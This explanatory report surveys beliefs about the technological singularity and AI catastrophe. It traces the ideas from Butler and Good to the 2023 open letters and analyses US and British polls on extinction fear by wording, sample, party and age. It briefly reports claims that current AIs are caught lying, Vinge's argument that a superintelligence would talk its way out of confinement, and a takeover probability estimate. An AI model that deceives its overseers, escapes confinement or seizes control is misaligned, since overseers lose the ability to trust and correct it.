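# Belief in the singularity and AI catastrophe in the technology industry and among the public

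## What people believe about the singularity and AI catastrophe, and where the ideas came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. For decades, the people who predicted it were mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and members of a few mailing lists. Now the heads of AI companies predict it too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity" and that the result would be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Other people who work on the same technology think it may kill everyone. One can study what people believe about this, and how they came to believe it, without first settling who is right.

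Writers often use the main terms in this subject loosely, so this section begins with definitions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI roughly as capable as a human across the full range of intellectual work. Superintelligence, the next milestone, is an AI better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Many expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and each new version is better at designing the next. People in the industry usually write "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, for much the same thing. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI, and p(doom) is a person's own estimate of its probability.

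"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge insisted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence is essential to it and that faster progress alone would not count. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it by pace, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in MIT Libraries, *Year 145*, 2011). There is no agreed test for either definition. Altman announced that we were in the singularity, then five months later said humanity was only "on the eve" of it, in remarks reported by Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. A person's agreement that the singularity is near therefore tells us little about their beliefs unless we know what they mean by the word.

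### Two questions and five camps

People often confuse the question of whether AI will soon surpass humans with the question of whether the result would be good or catastrophic. Being confident about the first doesn't settle the second. The British statistician I. J. Good saw this as early as 1959, in a passage collected in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good expected machines to design better machines in an "explosion", which might bring "a Utopia or … the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

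People who disagree sharply about the outcome can therefore agree about nearly everything else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use the term "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming every obstacle. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The table shows where the main camps stand on the two questions.

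| Camp | A holder of the view | Will AI soon surpass humans? | Good or catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful singularity believers | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | Yes, by about 2030 | Good |
| The concerned | Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | Probably | Probably catastrophic |
| Effective accelerationists | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Yes, unless regulators obstruct it | Good; delay is the danger |
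| Critics who stress present harms | Timnit Gebru, computer scientist | They distrust the question | Harm has already begun |
| Those who expect institutions to set the pace | Kapoor and colleagues | Capabilities will rise quickly, effects more slowly | It depends on institutions |

Hopeful believers and effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, can answer the two questions the same way but differ on policy. *Silicon Valley-isms*, a glossary from the University of Southern California (USC), associates accelerationism with extreme deregulation and includes Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on its reading list. In December 2026 Altman described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but, in the same interview, asked governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence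 that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". Between July and December, Altman's answer on capability stayed roughly the same while he spoke less hopefully about the outcome, though two podcast appearances are too little evidence to tell whether he changed his mind or only his emphasis.

People who are concerned about AI catastrophe often point to the behaviour of existing systems. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that "we're catching our AIs lying", a remark quoted in the British magazine Prospect. He thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but this report counts as concerned anyone who thinks it is a serious possibility. Sceptics, who think catastrophe is very unlikely or too speculative to act on, also differ in their views. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than nuclear war, but he and Andreessen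 do not necessarily agree on other questions.

Critics who stress present harms don't fit this scheme well, and they would blame the scheme. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Gebru and three co-authors replied that the harms worth attention were already happening, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power, and that companies were responsible for them. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the vision of autonomous machines outperforming humans. They think this vision misunderstands intelligence, which they consider social, and that pursuing it gives power to an engineering elite. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru among researchers who dispute the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI. These views matter for interpreting polls, because a respondent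 who holds them may call extinction unlikely and still be deeply worried about AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan separate the two questions in another way. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, but they hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, many determinists predict rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and a common reply is that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply and then ask how to make drug testing faster. Their position develops *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The essay counts electricity as a normal technology, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

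These are the positions of people who write about AI for a living or build it. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* described such groups as factions that mostly promote their own view without acknowledging that others exist. An ordinary person answering a poll need not belong to any of them.

### From Butler to the open letters

Almost every part of the modern argument is older than the modern computer industry. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a young Englishman in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch. He predicted that machines would succeed humanity and keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, probably in greater comfort than before, and he urged readers to destroy every machine immediately. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that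 the letter reached a wider public in 1872, when Butler reworked it for the novel *Erewhon*. Later fiction, from the play *R.U.R.* to the film *The Terminator*, continued the theme.

In 1965 Good supplied what Butler lacked, a mechanism faster than evolution. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at all such activities can design better machines, and an intelligence explosion follows. The short argument spread largely through quotation. A Gizmodo article calls it a proof that discussions of AI rarely leave out, but ends the quotation just before Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Readers who know only the famous lines may also miss how hopeful Good was. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends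 on building such a machine early.

Vinge used the word "singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity", but apparently meant technological progress in general. Vinge also argued that competition made the singularity impossible to prevent and that a superintelligence would talk its way out of confinement, and he named human extinction as one possible result. He delivered the essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and the *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine of the Californian counterculture, printed a version the same year.

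Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), trace today's debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, and to Vinge in particular, and call it a scandal that the dream is still shaping them. They have a point about transmission. As an account of origins the claim is too short, since Muehlhauser's timeline shows the main arguments in print well before Vinge, many of them in the work of working scientists. (Muehlhauser was no neutral party. He then ran an institute devoted to AI risk.)

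From 1991 the extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other biological limits, debated these ideas on a mailing list. According to Muehlhauser, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public many ideas first discussed there, but subscribers had agreed to keep the early exchanges private. Kurzweil took the hopeful version to general readers in a 2005 book. He argued that information technology improves exponentially, so the twenty-first century should bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the old rate. Bill Gates endorsed the book on its jacket, and Singularity University opened in 2008 to prepare executives and entrepreneurs for the future it described. Kurzweil's bestselling sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the optimism and the timetable, with the singularity due by 2045.

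Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, at first wanted to hasten the singularity but later warned about it. He added the claim that a superintelligence would not share human goals unless someone solved alignment first. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, the forum at the centre of what became the rationalist community, and through it the argument reached programmers, donors and future employees of AI companies. He also opens a long technical paper on the intelligence explosion by quoting Good's paragraph. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the argument in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk recommended to his followers within weeks of publication.

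In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a second open letter, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letters added little to the argument, but they brought it to the attention of newspapers and parliaments, with the support of people building the technology.

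A sequence like this shows which ideas were published and by whom, but not how many readers believed them. USC's glossary says Silicon Valley "almost universally" treats the singularity as a foregone conclusion, but it cites no survey.

### Believing, estimating, worrying and ranking

Even when researchers do ask people, they may be asking about different states of mind. Believing a claim means accepting it as true, but the claim may be weak. A person can believe that "AI could destroy humanity" and still think it very unlikely. A probability estimate is how likely the person thinks the event is. Worry is a feeling that depends heavily on salience, or how readily the matter comes to mind. Priority is how important the person considers the matter compared with other concerns, such as the cost of living.

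People can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still respond to it differently. Suppose two people both put the probability of human extinction from AI at 1%. One carries on as before, while the other multiplies 1% by eight billion people, gets 80 million expected deaths, and changes career. The second person's reasoning is common in effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's money and career. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader recalled that many people had dismissed arguments from tiny probabilities and vast stakes as "mathematical blackmail", and that advocates then began to stress that the probability was not tiny.

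The number most often quoted, p(doom), looks like the most exact of these measures and has serious problems of its own. Isaac King set out the main one in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). Some people mean the chance that AI kills us within ten years and others the chance within two centuries, while others still mean the chance given that superintelligence arrives. The same comment on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes splitting the figure into two parts, and the arithmetic shows why. If we set aside disasters caused by weaker systems, then

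p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom, given AGI).

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% while holding very different beliefs. One might think AGI is only 20% likely this century but has an even chance of causing disaster if it comes. The other might be certain that AGI will come and think it 90% likely to go well. The first person doubts the singularity and fears it, while the second is close to being a hopeful believer, but a survey that records only the 10% doesn't show this difference.

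The definition of "doom" also varies, and a person's p(doom) can change with it. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out the estimates that Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, published for different outcomes. He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover and 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI. Nearly half of that 20% came from causes other than takeover, such as war. He gave a 46% probability to humanity having irreversibly "messed up" its future within the same ten years.

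Most published figures come with no such breakdown. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates ranging from 10–25% (Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei) to 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10–20%, saying that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". King suspects that a high p(doom) also signals membership in the group of people worried about AI, so a stated number may partly reflect a person's social circle. He labels the essay "complete speculation", and it draws on arguments on Twitter rather than on data.

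A study's method limits which of these states of mind it can measure. Pollsters who sample at random from the whole population can estimate how many people accept a given statement or rank AI above other concerns. Opt-in panels, which anyone may join, are less reliable for such estimates. With either kind of sample, answers may change with the wording and framing of the question, and pollsters also learn little about whether respondents had considered the matter before being asked. Interviewers and ethnographers can learn people's reasons and who persuaded them, but they rely on small samples and on memories that people may have made more coherent over time. Researchers who analyse films or news can establish what audiences were shown, but not how they interpreted it. Testing cause and effect requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either an alarming article or something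 else. These experiments usually cover too little time. Most measure belief minutes after a single article, whereas someone who works in AI may have spent years among people who discuss the subject constantly.

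## How many people expect AI to end humanity, and how the question changes the answer

In US polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who fear or expect that AI will end humanity ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and got 45%. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a magazine's poll of registered voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

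| Pollster | Question | Answer options | Sample | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very, somewhat, not so, not at all | US adults, by random telephone dialling | Released 30 September 2026 | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| YouGov | How concerned the person is that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Very, somewhat, not very, not at all, not sure | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
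| Yahoo/YouGov | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | Very, somewhat, not very, not at all | 1,770 adults, opt-in panel | 23–27 October 2025 | 20% very, 34% somewhat (53% after rounding) |
| The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The public summary gives only the total for "likely" | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% |
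| The Argument | Which issues matter most to the voter | Top two | The same voters | The same dates | 6% |

### "Concerned" and "likely"

Quinnipiac's question is easy to say yes to because the danger only has to "threaten" human survival, and "could potentially" weakens even that. Nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates the result as a belief that there is a risk. That is fair if the risk can be tiny, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect to die. Other pollsters used mild wordings in the same month and also found majorities. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds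 saw a moderate risk, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has polled Americans and Britons about AI risk, pointed out that people may use it to report how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some combination. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction but finds the thought unbearable might say "very concerned", while someone who thinks there is a 40% chance, spread over the next thousand years, but feels little anxiety might say "not very concerned".

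Asking people how concerned they are about extinction from AI, rather than how likely they think it is, need not change the total much. Rethink Priorities quotes a YouGov poll from the spring of 2023 in which 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely and 46% were very or somewhat concerned about it. But the concerned respondents can't all have been anxious people. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults that April how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, only 28% said a fair amount or more, and fewer than one in ten said a lot.

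Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern in 2026, six months apart, and got 73% and 45%. Part of the gap arises because YouGov offered "not sure" and 18% chose it, whereas about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54%, which is still about 19 points lower. The milder wording must account for some of the remaining gap, and telephone interviewing may account for some too. Concern may also have changed between the polls, since Quinnipiac polled after a month of public warnings about AI, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern rising in at least one part of the public. These two polls can't show how much each cause contributed. To find out, a pollster would have to put both wordings to random halves of one sample in the same week. Yahoo/YouGov used this design in October 2025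 for a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House.

Naming AI in the question seems to matter less than one might expect. When YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that an unspecified "technology" would end the human race, 41% said they were. Either they already had AI in mind, or much of what pollsters record as fear of AI is a general unease about technology.

Most of the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who thought it likely that AI "will destroy humanity" said "somewhat likely" rather than "very likely", and respondents had no "not sure" option. The figure is therefore less firm than it looks, although the question asked about probability rather than concern and "will destroy humanity" contains no hedge. A majority also called each of the poll's four other predictions likely, including positive ones, with 60% expecting AI to help solve problems like cancer and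 climate change. Some answers even conflicted, since 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both likely.

Many respondents probably said yes to whatever sounded possible, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. This is more plausible than a consistent belief in both predictions, though they can be reconciled with some effort, since a machine need not be cleverer than people to escape their control. Another result from the same survey also suggests acquiescence. Only 47% said AI's overall effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least about 6% of the sample thought AI likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

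Yahoo/YouGov also set no time limit, so a respondent who expected the end in five thousand years could call it likely. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities tested the effect of a limit and found that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The YouGov poll that spring, with no limit, found 44%. The answer scales differed, so the three figures aren't directly comparable, but leaving out the time limit clearly makes a higher figure more likely.

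### Samples and dates

The Argument also asked about likelihood, seven months after Yahoo/YouGov, and got a figure half as high. A drop in fear over those months is a poor explanation, because YouGov's question about the end of the human race drew 46% in its 2023 poll of 20,810 adults and 45% in the spring of 2026.

The difference between adults and registered voters can't explain the gap either. About 68% of Yahoo/YouGov's sample were registered voters. If only 27% of them had answered "likely", the total would have been about 51% even if every other respondent had said "likely". The remaining possible explanations are the wording, the answer options and how each pollster found its respondents. "Extinct" is narrower than "destroy humanity", which some people may take to mean the ruin of art, work or human company. A question asked on its own also gives people less encouragement to say yes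 than one in a list of five predictions. It is impossible to tell how much each factor mattered without The Argument's full questionnaire.

All these figures depend partly on how the pollster finds respondents. YouGov draws them from an opt-in panel and weights their answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the country on age, sex, race, education, region and voting record. In the spring 2026 poll, the weights ranged from about 0.05 to 5, so one person's answer could count nearly a hundred times as much as another's.

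Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. People who sign up for surveys may be more at ease online than others of the same age and schooling, which is a particular problem in surveys about AI. Some also click through without reading to collect the payment. If one respondent in ten chooses between yes and no at random, a belief that nobody holds will appear to have 5% support. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

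Errors like this distort small percentages the most. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 3% picked a zombie apocalypse. Presumably most of them were joking or not paying attention, and the same may be true of a few percentage points of any opt-in poll result on extinction.

Roser therefore limits the comparison to five surveys that used probability samples. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers. Pew, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos used online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by post. The pollsters asked about AI in different ways, but in all five surveys more Americans were negative than positive about it.

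The size of the majority depended on the options. Pew offered a middle answer, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but a middle answer seems to attract mainly people who would otherwise have given a mildly favourable one.

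This is good evidence that Americans are generally unhappy about AI, but it isn't evidence about extinction, which none of the five questions in Roser's comparison mentions. The only result Roser cites on extinction is Quinnipiac's 73%. That poll has the best sample in the table but the softest wording. The weakness of opt-in panels also doesn't explain why Quinnipiac's figure is the highest, since careless or obliging respondents would tend to raise YouGov's 45%.

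### An average that describes almost nobody

Pollsters can avoid the vagueness of words like "likely" and "concerned" by asking for a number. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%. The 2,407 respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in platform, and the researchers used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population.

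Americans' mean estimate of p(doom) was about 25%, but a minority who gave very high figures pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance at all.

In an invented example, ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 35, 50, 60 and 80%, which gives the same mean (26%), median (15%) and most common answer (1%) as the real survey. Six of the ten answers are below the mean, and none is very near it. The three highest answers make up 190 of the 260 points in the total. If the person who answered 80% said 30% instead, the mean would drop to 21%. For this reason Rethink Priorities advises anyone reporting such figures to show the whole distribution.

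The numbers also help show what people mean by the words. In the April survey, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely", but in June only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference, but people evidently use "not at all likely" for a range of small chances as well as for none. That spring, 44% of YouGov's respondents said "likely", while the median estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey was 15%. If the two samples held similar views, some of the people who said "somewhat likely" probably had in mind a chance well below 50%.

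The numbers may still be unreliable. Rethink Priorities warns that people who give a probability may not grasp what it implies, and its own results support the warning. A 15% chance of extinction is close to the odds of dying in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Half the public put the chance at 15% or higher, yet an estimated 68% worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

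### When nobody mentions AI first

In all the questions so far, the pollster raised the idea of AI ending humanity. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain, again from Prolific, to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, without offering a list. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies into categories and then checked its work by hand.

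An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI as something that could end humanity. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events got 25%. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, had earlier asked Americans an open question of this kind, and about 7% named AI.

When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them pick up to three causes, about 17% chose robots or AI, nearly double the 9% among people who wrote their own answers. Those people nearly always gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average, which should have made every share in YouGov's poll smaller. Climate change, unlike AI, did get a smaller share from the list, 38%. Rethink Priorities offers two guesses about why AI's share rose. Perhaps people don't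 think of AI on their own but find it plausible once somebody suggests it. Or perhaps they do think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until a list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. The survey provides no way to tell which guess is right, but if it is the second, the 9% undercounts real belief.

In the United States, 16% picked robots or AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, against 55% for nuclear war. Ten weeks later, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone who gives AI a better than even chance of causing extinction cannot consistently think three other causes are more likely. They must regard AI as the most likely cause and should pick it from the list. By that reasoning, no more than about 16% of Americans gave AI a better than even chance of causing extinction. The other 37 percentage points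 must come from people who meant something weaker by "likely", took "destroy" to mean less than extinction, or had never compared AI with anything else.

The figure is even smaller when people must choose only one cause. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of Americans, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which came last of the five options.

### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument's poll has the widest gap, and within a single sample. In that poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues. About 2% therefore did both, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. About 4% of all voters ranked AI that high without thinking extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were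 hardly more inclined than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

The poll's title says that these voters "don't care", which overstates the evidence. A voter allowed only two choices may well pick prices and healthcare and still put AI third. People also call AI risk a priority when they don't have to choose it over other issues. In June 2023 an estimated 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's open letter, which calls for treating the risk as "a global priority". Still, it's odd to think human extinction likely and rank it below two other issues, and there are several possible explanations.

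One possible explanation is that people feel helpless. Voters have little reason to name an issue if they think no candidate would deal with it, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 86% in the same poll supported making those companies meet independent safety standards, and people who had given up would have less reason to support that. People can also distrust parties and companies without feeling helpless, and none of these pollsters asked the voters who expected extinction whether they thought anything could prevent it.

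Respondents may also adjust their answers to make a good impression. Some may go along with an alarming suggestion to be agreeable or to avoid seeming naive, while others may hide a real fear to avoid seeming unhinged. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for hidden views by asking people to guess how many Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held that view themselves. The gap suggests a little concealment, but it may equally show that people are bad at guessing what others think, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. Concealment would mean that more people expect extinction than say so, which would make the low priority they give AI harder to understand.

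The belief may be weak. Rethink Priorities worries about "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about a subject they have hardly considered. If many answers were of this kind, we would expect both the inconsistent replies to Yahoo/YouGov and the rise in AI's share when it appears on a list. Such an opinion would probably not change how a person votes. This explanation has the most evidence, although the evidence comes from samples other than The Argument's.

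The results also fit well with the idea that people worry less about distant dangers. People who think extinction likely in fifty years, or at no particular date, can reasonably put this year's rent first. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting general harm from it than with expecting extinction, perhaps because people can picture losing a job and prepare for it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs likewise think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

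Jain draws a comparison with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but until the Supreme Court overturned it, they gave little sign of how much this would hurt Republicans in 2022.

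## How belief differs by politics, experience and country

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end the human race. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Sampling error can't explain the 19-point rise among liberals. Even if the later poll had included only 250 liberals, the margin of error on their figure would be about six points either way, or somewhat more after weighting.

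The timing of the change among liberals is less clear. If liberals make up roughly three in ten adults, a 19-point rise among them should have added nearly six points to the national figure, but that figure hardly changed between 2023 and the spring of 2026. Either moderates became less worried over those years, or much of the rise among liberals came after that spring.

Other polls show party gaps of very different sizes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wide gap in September 2026 over whether the risks of AI are "very serious". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a probability sample, found a narrow gap in summer 2026 over whether AI would be good or bad for the country. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found practically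 no gap in general concern in June 2025.

| Question | Pollster and date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
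| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |

Part of the variation comes from the groups compared. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so comparing liberals with conservatives will usually show a wider gap than comparing parties. The gap also depends on the subject of the question. In the survey about "a technology", Democrats were 36 points more likely than Republicans to worry about technology's effect on the environment and 26 points more likely to worry about its effect on economic inequality. The nine-point gap on human extinction is small by comparison. *Most Americans think artificial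 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also describes worry about AI as crossing party lines, and reports that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

One explanation is party loyalty. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and opposes slowing AI down, so Democrats may have come to see AI as his project. Trust has followed this pattern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The two parties had distrusted AI companies equally, but a 12-point gap opened between them. Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score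 was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later.

Trust in regulators differs from opinion about extinction but could affect it, since people who think nobody competent is watching the AI companies have a reason to expect worse from them. But party loyalty doesn't explain all of the change. General concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while their own party held the presidency. Conservatives' fear of extinction also stayed the same after Trump took office, though party loyalty should have reduced it.

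A second possibility is that the people giving the warnings persuade only liberals. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This would explain why conservatives' views didn't change, and it fits a late rise among liberals, since warnings from the industry multiplied in 2026. But liberals have the lower opinion of AI companies, so it is odd that they are the ones who believe the companies' chief executives. Perhaps they take the warnings as an admission of guilt, while conservatives take them as a sales pitch, but that is a guess. A test of messages on a small group also can't show how the whole country responded.

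Rivalry with China helps to explain why people who fear that AI could destroy humanity disagree about policy, but not why more liberals than conservatives have that fear. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but many, particularly Trump's voters, also wanted to stay ahead of other countries. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone can still think it would be worse to let China build it first.

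Liberals might also have come to dislike AI for more immediate reasons, such as the threat to jobs, and that dislike might have affected their answers about extinction. In early 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But the dislike that grew fastest that year was opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area, which rose between the winter and summer surveys by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. If this kind of dislike also made people more afraid of extinction, conservatives should have become more afraid too.

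Party loyalty is the explanation with the most evidence, and nearly all of that evidence is about trust. To separate these explanations, a pollster would need to ask the extinction question every month and see whether the figure for liberals jumped after the inauguration or after the warnings.

### Young and old

Age groups have moved in opposite directions too. According to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

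Whether the young or the old are more worried about AI depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say they were more concerned than excited, at 59%. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on the country, the same age group was the least pessimistic, with 30% expecting a negative effect, compared with 47% of adults under 30. The two results can both be right, because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement. Hardly anyone over 65 is excited about AI (4%), so even mild unease can outweigh their excitement.

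None of these questions is about extinction, and the rise among young adults may have more to do with jobs. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Young adults are also more liberal than older adults, so some of the same people may account for both the trend by age and the trend by ideology.

### Using AI and working in technology

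People who use AI more tend to expect less harm from it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. These figures alone do not establish that using AI makes people less worried about it.

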